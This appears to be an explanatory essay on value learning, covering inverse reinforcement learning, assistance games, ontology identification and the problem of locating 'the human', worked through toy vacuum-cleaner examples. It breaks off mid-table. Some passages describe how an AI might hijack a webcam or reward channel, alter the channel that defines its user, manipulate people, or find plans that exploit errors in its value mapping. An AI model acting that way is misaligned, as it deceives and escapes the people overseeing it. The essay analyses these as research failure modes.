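# Value learning without a given ontology or human model: how an AI could find the people whose values it should learn

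## What value learning assumes about the human

Value learning is the proposal that an AI should infer what people want from evidence about them and act on it, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. The formal work goes back to about 2000 and deals mostly with evidence from people's behaviour. Sotala points out in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values, which makes it harder to design a machine to learn them.

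Value learning is proposed because people who write goals by hand tend to get them slightly wrong. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. A designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for cleaning up dirt, and its best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah (2018) doubts that anyone can write down a good specification just by thinking hard, since even small errors can lead to bad results. Machine learning is good at using data to narrow a vast space of hypotheses, so perhaps it could use data to find the right goal too.

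A toy version of the vacuum cleaner's world is small enough to work through by hand. There are two squares, left and right, each either clean or dirty, and the cleaner stands on one of them. A person steers it by remote control with three commands: left, right and suck. After each command a sensor reports whether the square under the cleaner is clean or dirty. Suction removes the dirt nine times in ten, a move into the wall does nothing, and no new dirt appears. An AI that is supposed to learn what the person wants receives a log of commands and readings:

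*suck, clean, right, dirty, suck, clean*

A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does after each sequence of observations. In this example, the person's policy might be "suck if the last reading was dirty, otherwise move". A *utility function* is a rule that assigns each possible history of the world a number for how good it is. One utility function adds up the number of clean squares at every step, giving later steps slightly less weight. An *ontology* is the set of states, objects and variables in which a model describes the world. The ontology here has eight states, because the cleaner can be in two positions and each of the two squares can be clean or dirty. The model adds rules for how states change and what the sensor reports in each.

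The AI can use those rules to deduce that the cleaner started on the left, even though the log doesn't record its starting position. If it had started on the right, the second command would have pushed it into the wall, and the sensor would still have read clean.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a number to each state, and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) set out this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. The observer knows the states, the actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another, but not the reward.

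The assumption of optimality turns each choice into a constraint. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, slides for a robotics course, derives it in a few lines. Let V(s) be the value of a state, meaning the reward there plus the discounted value of what the person's policy leads to afterwards. Suppose the person chooses action a₁ in state s. For that to be the best choice, the following must hold for every other action a:

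R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The reward R(s) and the discount factor γ appear on both sides, so they drop out, leaving the requirement that the chosen action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Ng and Russell characterise the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every constraint, so any log is consistent with a person who wants nothing. Because the set always has more than one member, the observer needs a further rule for choosing among the candidates.

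Later versions of the method allow for mistakes by assuming that the person usually picks better actions over worse ones. They start with a prior probability for each candidate reward and update it as the log comes in. For example, at one point in the vacuum log, the cleaner is on the right and the sensor has just read dirty. One candidate reward gives a point per step for each clean square, and another gives a point per step for having the cleaner on the right. Suppose the person looks one step ahead and picks each command with a probability proportional to e^(3v), where v is the reward they expect from that command.

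- If the person wants clean squares, they expect 1.9 points from sucking (the left square is already clean, and the suction works nine times in ten) and 1 point from moving either way. They suck with probability 0.88.
- If the person wants the cleaner on the right, they expect 1 point from sucking or from bumping into the right-hand wall, and nothing from going left. They suck with probability 0.49.

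The person chose the suck action. An AI that began with even odds now assigns a probability of about 64 per cent to the person wanting clean squares, and after five such choices it would assign 95 per cent. This calculation relies on the e^(3v) rule, which somebody has to supply. The rule is a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's wants and beliefs produce behaviour, mistakes included. The rule can't be read off the log, and a different one can lead the AI to infer different wants from the same entries.

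### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the plan of having an AI observe people, learn their reward function and adopt it. The first is that the robot would adopt desires that make sense only for the human. If it learned from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it would want coffee itself. They fix this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising reward *for the human*, which it gets better at as it learns what that reward is. The second, deeper flaw is that the plan treats people as experts who ignore the robot, so they never deliberately teach it, for example by explaining the steps or showing it where the spare coffee is.

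Their alternative, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is now generally known as an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot, who share one reward function. The definition includes a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, the probabilities of moving between states given both players' actions, and a set of possible values for a parameter θ on which the reward depends. The starting state and θ are drawn at random. Both players know the distribution θ came from, but only the human sees its value. At every step, both players see the current state and act, and each sees what the other did. Because they receive the same reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason to learn.

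A small example from the paper shows why teaching matters. A human can make two items in total, any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, the human very slightly prefers paperclips and, ignoring the robot, makes two of them. If the robot began with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely and treats this choice as expert behaviour, it infers only that θ exceeds one half. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, their own output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Expert behaviour teaches the robot less well in this example, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstration is not, in general, part of the best pair of policies.

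They also prove that an assistance game can be reduced to a single-player problem. Finding the best joint plan for two players with private information generally takes an enormous amount of computation, but in an assistance game the only private information is θ, which never changes. The number of hidden states in the single-player problem is the number of world states times the number of possible θs, which is sixteen for the vacuum world with the two candidate rewards above. The robot only needs to track the current state and its belief about θ. This reduction depends on both players seeing the same state, described in the same terms, and on each knowing what the other just did.

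### What the log already contains

Both frameworks treat the human's wants as unknown but take a surprising amount about the human as given. The vacuum log clearly illustrates these assumptions.

Somebody chose the log's ontology of squares, dirt and suction. A camera in the room would record pixels instead, and a physicist's model might contain only particles. The choice of ontology also limits which preferences the AI can represent. If the person steers around the left square because a cat is asleep there, no utility function over the eight states can express that reason, since none of the states contains a cat.

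Value learning also assumes that somebody has already identified the human. All the commands in the log are taken to come from one person, so the log doesn't record who gave each one. If a flatmate picks up the remote halfway through, the log doesn't show the change, and the AI fits a single set of preferences to two people's commands.

The AI is also given the person's inputs and outputs. The entries alternate, and the AI knows that *suck* is something the person did and *dirty* is something the person saw. It doesn't have to work out whether the cat stepped on the button, or whether the person was looking at the floor instead of the reading.

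The separation of the person from the squares is an example of a *Cartesian boundary*, named after Descartes's division of mind from matter. This is the assumption that an agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. *Agents over Cartesian World Models* divides such a picture into four kinds of object (actions, observations, states of the environment and internal states of the agent) and four maps between them (observe, orient, decide and execute). In the vacuum world, the environment consists of the squares and the cleaner, and the person's mind is outside it. The floor can influence the person only through the sensor reading. The world has no state in which the person has fallen asleep or died, because the person is not part of it.

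These assumptions are reasonable for some tasks. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of an expert parking a car. Instruments can record the car's position and the driver's control signals, and a simulator can supply the dynamics. Logs from a social network also nearly meet the assumptions, since a computer can store what was on the screen and where the user clicked. Films and history books fit them poorly. In a video of two pilots flying a plane, the frames show only part of the situation and often jump forward in time, and an action may be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the co-pilot.

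They then extend the example: someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex, and the question is whether the blow counts as an action that is informative about his values. Philosophers and neuroscientists might look at the mental processes that came before it, but an algorithm working from the video never observes those. If its designers add ready-made software for recognising actions, they have answered the question for it, perhaps without noticing. So where to draw the line between what a person does and what merely happens in their body is a substantive assumption about how values relate to behaviour, and that assumption is built into the vacuum log before any learning starts.

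### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Whether these assumptions matter depends on what the AI is for. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a spectrum of value learning from narrow to ambitious. At the narrow end, the AI learns a person's near-term goals, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. At the ambitious end, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow, or to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared.

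Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, draws the distinction a little differently. He defines narrow value learning as producing wanted behaviour in a limited domain, with no expectation that the behaviour will carry over to novel circumstances. Plain imitation therefore counts as narrow, even if the machine never represents a goal. He considers nearly all research on learning preferences narrow in this sense, including most inverse reinforcement learning. He also treats narrowness as a matter of degree, with examples ranging from an algorithm that learns which food someone likes to one that works out their life goals and helps them succeed.

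In narrow value learning, the assumptions are mostly harmless because people keep supplying what the AI lacks. Engineers choose a suitable sensor, an account or login settles whose wishes count, and the eight states are enough to model a floor. If the flatmate takes the remote, the room gets vacuumed badly and somebody complains. Christiano stresses that a narrow learner can keep gathering data and asking its users questions as circumstances change.

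An ambitious learner has to judge histories that nobody has seen while making large changes to the world. A utility function over the two squares gives the same score to a future in which the cat is well and one in which it isn't, provided the floor is equally clean. If "the human" is defined as whatever sends commands down a certain cable, the AI can also change what it is supposed to serve by changing what is at the other end. A machine that can persuade or drug people can influence them by routes missing from the list of inputs, so the Cartesian boundary is then false in a way that affects the plan.

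Even with unlimited computing power and data, value learning still needs a way to identify the human. Shah discusses ambitious value learning under that assumption, which would let one put a human in any simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far, and see what they do. To run that experiment, one must already know which part of the simulation is the human, and what counts as a memory or an action. A commenter objected that "pointing at what the 'human' is" is hard, and that the inconsistency of human wants causes further problems. Shah replied that the next four posts in the sequence made the commenter's points, except for the ones about pointing at the human and looking inside the brain. It is reasonable for a series of essays to leave those out, but the theory then takes the human as given.

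The distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning is not a reliable safeguard either. Christiano argues that the narrow approach may go much further than it seems, because people have clear near-term goals, such as remaining in effective control of their AI systems, and an AI could pursue those with all its ingenuity. He grants that this requires a robust formulation of "meaningful control", but holds that it avoids cases radically unlike those in training, since the AI can keep asking. This reply is good as long as there is someone to ask and the AI has not altered the channel that carries the answers. As an AI becomes more capable, even a modest goal like "keep my user in control" depends more on the AI having the right idea of who the user is.

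### Taking only the agent as given

Without the log, the AI has only its own model of the world, learned from whatever its sensors record. *The AI is the model* uses the term "native ontology" for the world-model that an AI uses to best predict the world. If a man named Charlie wants to go to the gym, the designers would like the AI to look at a great many atoms and find that want among them. But the thing Charlie wants is not any specific state of the native ontology. Seeing him as wanting anything requires a suitable level of description, and according to the essay, no single level is the true one.

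An AI in this position faces three questions that the log had answered or allowed its designers to answer:

1. Which ontology are the person's values written in, and how do they carry over to the AI's?
2. Which part or process of the modelled world is the person whose values count, and where do that person's inputs and outputs lie?
3. Which human model connects what the person wants and believes to what they do?

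One family of proposals tries to assume less by giving the AI no description of humans and taking only an agent as given. Taking "an agent" as given can mean either of two quite different starting points.

In one version, the AI is given a general definition of an agent, in the form of a test that doesn't mention humans and that any process in the world either passes or fails. The AI searches its world model for processes that pass, then tries to infer what each one wants. In the vacuum cleaner's flat, it would test the person, the flatmate, the cat and perhaps the thermostat. Someone would still have to specify which of the agents it found the AI should work for.

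In the other version, the given agent is the AI itself. Its designers know its inputs and outputs, such as pixels and motor commands, because they built it. Starting from these, the AI tries to infer what sort of world would produce its inputs, and whether that world contains someone whose wishes it should serve.

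## Whose description of the world the values are written in

A utility function gives a number to each history of the world, so it needs an ontology that specifies what a history is made of. In the vacuum world, "add up the clean squares" works because every state contains two squares, each clean or dirty. If the AI swaps that model for a better one that contains only particles, the rule has nothing to add up. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent has improved its model of the world and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one. *Ontology identification* is the wider problem of finding what a goal refers to in whatever model an AI ends up using.

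Designers could prevent the crisis by never letting the AI change its model, but an agent stuck with one ontology isn't very powerful. They could also define the goal in terms of the AI's inputs, such as a number arriving on a reward channel, because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about changes in the outside world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

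### A goal about carbon atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* examines the problem using a goal that seems perfectly precise. A *diamond maximizer* is an imaginary AI with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Stating this goal doesn't require settling what people value, so any remaining difficulty comes from describing the world.

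One starting point is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be turning its outputs into its inputs and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. A program that predicts a webcam's feed may contain a detailed model of the room, but there is no general rule for working out from an arbitrary program how many diamonds there are. Asking AIXI for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because it could build a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures.

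Suppose the designers instead allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of atoms as physicists understood them around 1900. Every hypothesis now contains a list of atoms and their bonds, and a short program can count the diamond in it. Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person who wanted diamonds would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and keep pursuing diamonds, but this agent has no hypothesis of that kind. Its simplest available explanation is a universe of old-fashioned atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It gives no value to diamonds in the real world, because it treats them as part of the simulation, and it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

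Writing the goal in today's physics would avoid this particular failure, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. According to Arbital, the problem is also likely to turn up long before an AI discovers new physics. A practical AI would represent an aeroplane's wings as wings and use atoms only for chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, the old counting program would stop working, even though the AI's physics hadn't changed.

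Translating the goal also involves decisions about what is valuable. Once the diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities takes a position on chimpanzees. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues more generally that people revise their concepts when they meet something sufficiently new, in ways that depend on their values, so data about their current concepts isn't enough to predict the revisions. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks whether a translator might answer the easy questions and a few of the hard ones without being extendable to the rest.

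The AI could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would first have to find them in its new model. If its goal describes them as things made of carbon atoms, it has the same problem again. A commenter on Arbital's page replies that whatever mechanism first taught the AI what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. The commenter suspects the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, where people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it. That is a fair criticism of hand-written goals, but a value learner gets its goal from the behaviour of a person, who also has a model of the world.

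### The person's ontology or the AI's

The vacuum log in the previous section follows an example by the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, who adapted it from Russell and Norvig's textbook. She asks which ontology a value learner should use for the utility function it infers, and considers two options.

One option is to express the person's values in the AI's ontology. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by default, because it doesn't distinguish between the AI's ontology and the person's. Suppose the AI models each square as a number of dust particles on a surface, and it knows that the sensor reads "clean" whenever there are fewer than 5,000. The person knows nothing about particles and stops sucking when the sensor reads "clean", which usually leaves about 4,000. If the AI assumes that the person sees the world as it does, the person appears from the log to have repeatedly chosen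 not to remove the remaining dust, even though another command or two would have done so. The AI would naturally conclude that they like having 4,000 particles on each square, and if it acted on this, it would put dust back on a spotless floor.

Taylor gives the example of a person who gets a calculation wrong because they don't know about quantum physics. The AI must either conclude that the person wanted the result of the wrong calculation or treat it as a mistake. To treat it as a mistake and still learn the right values, the AI needs a human model that describes what the person thinks the world contains and how their goals in that picture relate to the AI's picture. The human model then has to include the person's ontology, so the AI has saved no work.

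The other option is to express the values in the person's ontology from the start. The AI infers both an ontology Ω_H and a utility function U_H over histories in it, using a human model that allows for mistakes. To use the AI's own predictions, it then needs an *ontology mapping* φ, which takes a history ω in the AI's ontology and returns a probability for each history in the person's ontology that might represent it. The AI's utility function is the average score of those histories:

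U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))]

The vacuum world is small enough to compute this. Let the person's utility be the number of clean squares at each of three steps, with weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. One square that stays clean throughout is worth 2.71, and two are worth 5.42. Suppose φ counts a surface with 100 particles as certainly clean and one with 20,000 as certainly dirty. At 4,000 it is uncertain whether the person would call the floor clean if they knew what was on it, and gives "clean" a probability of 0.6. The AI has time for one of two plans:

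- It can scrub the left square down to 100 particles and leave 20,000 on the right. φ maps this to a history with one clean square, so U_AI is 2.71.
- It can skim both squares down to 4,000. φ maps this to a history with two clean squares with probability 0.6 and to one with none with probability 0.4, so U_AI is 0.6 × 5.42, or about 3.25.

The AI skims both squares. If φ had given "clean" a probability of 0.4, skimming would have been worth only 2.17 and the AI would have scrubbed the left square. The decision depends on this probability, which measuring the dust can't determine because it concerns what the person means by "clean".

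Averaging works here because there is only one utility function. When the AI is unsure which utility function is correct, Taylor notes, it can't simply average over the candidates, because some may be "louder" than others. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it describes, but gives it ten times the weight in the average. She thinks some variant of minimax, a rule that picks the plan with the least bad worst case, might work.

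### Three ways of planning

Once the AI has an ontology, a utility function and a human model for the person, Taylor sees three ways it could choose a plan.

The AI can imitate the person by predicting what they would do and doing it, mistakes included. Taylor thinks imitation is mainly useful as part of other methods.

The AI can also look for the plan that comes out best in the person's own model. It then uses its skill at searching but not its better knowledge of the world. Taylor's example is a logic puzzle in which a person must set many true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions. The person can check a solution but could never have found it. In the vacuum cleaner example, this AI would find the shortest sequence of commands that gets both squares clean, and like the person, it would stop when the sensor read "clean".

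Commenting on Taylor's analysis, Paul Christiano pointed out that both methods work well only if the person could develop a model of the world as good as the AI's. He thought that if people could do that, value learning would probably be solved, at least at this level of detail.

The remaining method uses φ. The AI makes predictions with its own model and scores them with the translated utility function, so it can use everything it knows. But it also searches for plans that score highly under φ. Suppose the AI could pour clear resin over the whole floor, sealing in the dust under a spotless surface. If φ depends only on the number of particles on the surface, because someone fitted it to ordinary floors, it might assign probability 0.99 to both squares being clean. The resin plan then scores 5.37, far more than either honest plan. A plan can score highly because the floor is clean or because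 φ is wrong about that plan. A search through millions of strange plans has many chances to find such an error, so the AI may choose to make a floor that φ is wrong about, even if φ is right about nearly every floor anyone has seen.

Some of these errors would be much more serious than a sticky floor. Taylor imagines that states in the person's ontology include how much autonomy the person has, and hopes that φ would map histories in which the AI manipulates the person to histories in which their autonomy is low. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* explains why this is hard. People's goals are under-determined and easy to influence, and nobody has found a principled way to distinguish changing them well, by offering counsel or information, from changing them badly. φ would have to make that distinction correctly while the AI searched for ways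 around it.

Taylor concludes that the mapping would have to be very powerful and reliable, and she is pessimistic about the approach. Builders of her strongest model would have to more or less solve cognitive science to get the human model, and then also construct the mapping.

### Carrying a utility function to a new model

De Blanc had already written a program that finds a φ for very small worlds. His agent starts with a model that its programmers understand and have written a utility function for, and later comes to believe a new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states and use the same actions and sensor readings. In each model, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

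The program looks for a function φ from new states to old ones, and another function from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls the second function φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse. A good pair lets either model stand in for the other. If the agent takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get the new model's own prediction:

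φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The same should hold in the other direction. The translated states should also give the right sensor readings, so that A₀φ ≈ A₁. The program measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a prediction matches the true probabilities and grows as the prediction gives less probability to what happens. It starts from random values and makes small changes to reduce the total mismatch until no small change helps.

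De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best φ from ten runs was:

| Place in the new model | Old left end | Old second place | Old third place | Old right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
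| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translated utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the old second position, the translated function would give 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle.

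The fit is far from perfect even in this tiny world. When the agent moves right from the middle of the new corridor, it always reaches the fourth place. The old model, used as a stand-in, gives that outcome a probability of only 0.36, with 0.50 for the right end and 0.14 for staying in the middle, so this one prediction adds about 1.02 to the total mismatch. No translation could make the fit perfect, because the old corridor takes three moves to cross and the new one takes four.

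De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. The program can get stuck on a translation that no small change improves, as it did at several points in the corridor test. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, and when the states are continuous.

Matching the models by structure alone has a further weakness. Suppose both models include a coin under a rug that nobody will ever see or move. A φ that swaps heads and tails does exactly as well as one that doesn't, since every prediction comes out the same. If the goal was for the coin to lie heads up, the program may translate it into a goal of tails up. Few people care about such a coin, but people do care about many things they will never observe.

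The algorithm also takes the old ontology and its utility function as given, because a programmer wrote them. A value learner would have to infer both from behaviour before it could use the algorithm. *REPL's and ELK* later applies the same construction to eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to report what it knows). The method learns a mapping from the machine's states to the human's and applies the human's utility function to the result. This still leaves open which properties the mapping should have.

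### Values that may refer to nothing

The best-known formulation of this difficulty is John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*. A *latent variable* is a part of a model that helps explain observations but is not directly observed, such as another person's mood. Wentworth claims that people's values are a function of latent variables in their own models. For example, they want their friends to be happy, which is different from wanting to see smiles. The AI's model may have no variable that corresponds to the one they care about, and there may be nothing in the physical world that corresponds to it either.

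Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one of the worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. He would much prefer the world without it, but he will probably rank the two about equally unless the AI already considers the difference important enough to point out.

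Abram Demski develops the problem in a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, using depression as an example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose people could only think of it as one thing and wanted to be rid of it, while an AI understood all the linked phenomena and had no variable for depression. The AI should be able to help them more than they could help themselves. Trying to convince them that depression was cured would be a mistake, and adopting their cruder model would waste the AI's knowledge.

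Wentworth suggests treating the two ontologies as languages and looking for the most faithful translation. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, and in that case the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the best one available. He would have the AI use models that, according to people's own beliefs, track the things they care about. For example, someone might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression to judge how depressed they are better than they can themselves. They don't need to understand the theory, but they need good reasons to think it is about the thing that worries them. The AI therefore also has to learn the person's standards of evidence, and the person can be wrong about whom to trust.

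The problem is harder when the thing people care about doesn't exist. Demski describes a community that tries to keep the ghosts of its ancestors happy and explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. If its members learned that there were no ghosts, they could keep the rules and drop the explanation. They could abandon everything the ghosts had justified and keep only pleasures such as dancing. They could also try to work out which of their values they would have come to hold anyway. They might not trust their first reaction, so an AI that predicted it correctly still wouldn't know what they ought to want. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) states that changing your ontology generally changes your values. For example, nobody can give priority to civil rights without believing that they exist.

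One commenter on Demski's post wasn't very worried by the ghosts, because most of a person's motives, such as the urge to protect their family, would survive the loss of a belief in ghosts. Another observed that someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense, and an AI could find something of value in those other reasons. Both replies make the case less extreme, but the AI would still have to decide how much weight each motive deserves, and behaviour from before the discovery may fit several answers. If people and AIs tended to arrive at the same latent variables, as researchers on "natural latents" hope, fewer such cases would arise.

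### Whether to solve the problem by itself

Christiano doubted that ontology identification was worth working on separately. He saw it as a special case of what he calls the easy goal inference problem, which is to work out what a person wants given unlimited data about how they behave. He couldn't see how anyone would solve the larger problem without dealing with ontologies, or how a solution for ontologies would help with the rest of it.

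Taylor mostly agreed that a good enough account of human mistakes would also cover the mistakes people make because their ontology is wrong. She still saw two reasons to continue working on ontology identification. Easy versions of it could be useful outside value learning, for instance in an AI that carries out concrete physical tasks, and she saw few promising ways to attack goal inference directly. Christiano agreed with the second point but drew the opposite conclusion. He suspected that the easy goal inference problem was ill-posed, and he wanted to avoid any approach that depended on solving it. The ways around it that he knew defined everything in terms of human behaviour, so they also avoided ontology identification.

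They also disagreed about how widely a toy solution would apply. Taylor wanted a model with several levels of description that could retain the concept "diamond" while the AI learned new physics, and she thought it plausible that a few researchers could produce something useful in a few years. Christiano replied that much of what people know isn't a coarser summary of physical facts in any useful sense. Facts about his dog follow from the physical data and the laws of physics, but nobody represents or understands them that way. A method that worked for the concept "diamond" might therefore not help with this kind of knowledge.

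The exchange moved Taylor some way towards Christiano's view. She said she would now look for approaches to goal inference that avoid ontology identification. The most promising one she could think of was a variation on planning in the person's own model, adjusted for the AI's different predictions but without using the AI's internal representation. De Blanc's corridor gives Christiano's view some support. The program could match the two models because somebody had written both out in full, and nobody can do that for a person's model of the world.

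### When the weaker party's concepts run out

All of these proposals assume that the person's ontology is useful to the AI. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers what happens if it isn't. People can't give examples of options that no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. He sets aside whether this is possible and asks what success would look like in terms of the ants' own concepts. He answers with seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans.

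In the first, humans build bridges for the colonies and throw spears at anteaters. They never develop a theory of infectious disease, so they don't know what to do when the ants start dying in large numbers. In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the anteaters next to the ants to spear them. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they couldn't have ruled this out in advance, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards.

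In other memoirs, humans act under restrictions. Those who may only inform the ants can tell them where food is but can't explain a fungus. Those who may only take actions that ants would recognise lead infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Planning in the ants' model would run into the same limit, since an antifungal can't look like a good idea in a model that doesn't include fungus. Another group treats the Ant Hill as sacred and may do anything except alter it. They fill planet after planet with people working to protect the ants on Earth, but the ants can never leave, because a colony in space would need a different kind of hill.

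The last memoir comes closest to planning with φ. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, amid controversy, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question means anything, since ants that could understand the option would no longer be the same kind of creature. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain instead, it would be acting mainly on its own view of what is good for them. In Taylor's terms, φ has to map this journey to some history in the ants' ontology, and if none resembles it, whoever builds φ is choosing the values.

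Conitzer allows that many alignment researchers may have a more modest AI in mind. With language, culture and some help from AI, people might be able to learn to understand anything significant, and so still contribute usefully to decisions. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to the limit, but he sees no grounds for confidence in it, noting that people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its development. They can nevertheless judge whether a physicist is trustworthy, and Demski's proposal relies on that kind of judgement. It requires someone who can form beliefs about whether the AI's models track what they care about, and the ants can't form such beliefs about the Council's models.

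## Why it is hard to say which part of the world is the human

Even if the ontology is settled and the AI can translate between its own model of the world and the person's, it still has to find the person. This problem did not arise with the vacuum log, because every command from the remote control counted as the person's. But a full model of the flat contains cells, organs, a person, a cat and a household, and none of them is labelled as the human.

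Wentworth (2018), in *ISO: Name of Problem*, described this difficulty and asked whether anyone knew what it was called. He imagines people pointing an AI at a group of humans and telling it to find out what they want. The AI might come back with any of these answers:

- They want friendship, challenge, status and so on.
- They want as many copies as possible of the information-carrying molecules in their cells.
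- They want to maximise entropy in the universe.
- They want to minimise physical action.

In physics, *action* is the difference between kinetic and potential energy, added up over the time a movement takes. Physicists can write the laws of motion as a rule that matter takes the path with the least action (strictly, a path where small changes make no difference to the total). Anyone who points at a human is also pointing at atoms that obey this rule, and at an organism that natural selection shaped to copy its genes. Wentworth asks what data the AI could use to work out which of these the person meant.

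Some of these answers describe a person better than others. "Copies of genes" describes the selection of people's ancestors well, but it makes false predictions about the many people who use contraception. "Action" fits anything a body can do, because all of it obeys the laws of physics. It fits a person who cleans the floor as well as one who doesn't, so an AI that adopted this answer would learn nothing about how to help either.

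An AI that observes a person and a nearby squirrel has to know whose values to serve, even though the two share no atoms. One commenter thought this made it irrelevant that the candidates were made of the same atoms. But the squirrel is the easier case, because a gesture or a camera angle can separate it from the person, while any gesture towards a person is also a gesture towards their cells.

### Letting the data format decide

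Another commenter replied that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't require an answer to Wentworth's question. Suppose engineers want a car to drive as people do, so they collect video from inside cars or logs of each car's position over time. Nearly all the interesting variation in this data comes from the drivers' choices, so a reward function that reproduces it will be about driving, even if the algorithm never distinguishes the driver from the car. The programmers chose the level when they chose a format for the data, the reward function and the actions. A reward function that takes only positions and speeds as inputs can't represent a preference for more copies of a gene.

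Engineers seldom have to ask which part of the world is the human, because for narrow value learning they can describe a person's behaviour as positions and speeds. Most of what people want from their lives can't be expressed that way, so an ambitious value learner needs a richer format, which again allows unwanted answers about which part of the world is the human. For example, a recording of everything in a person's flat varies with the weather, the cat and the person's blood sugar as well as with the person's choices. If programmers filtered out the rest by hand, they would be deciding for the AI what counts as a choice, including whether a pilot who hits back by reflex has made one.

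### How data can outweigh simplicity

The AI might also reject the unwanted answers by using a *simplicity prior*, a starting probability that favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Inverse reinforcement learning needs some rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, and a penalty for complexity is a common one. An account of a driver in terms of atoms would be far longer than one in terms of lanes and speeds. The commenter who proposed this expected the AI to prefer the simpler account even if it had a great deal of computing power. Someone replied that, with enough precise data, the accuracy of the physical model would outweigh the penalty.

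A small calculation shows how this could happen. Measure the length of each description in bits, and let every extra bit halve a hypothesis's starting probability. One model describes the person in terms of wants and beliefs. A physical model of the same person takes 1,000 bits more, so the odds against it start at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰¹ to 1. Suppose it predicts each observation better by 0.01 bit, which means that it typically gives what actually happens a probability about 0.7 per cent higher. After n observations, the odds in favour of the physical model are 2 to the power of

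0.01n − 1,000

| Observations | Exponent | Odds for the physical model |
|---|---|---|
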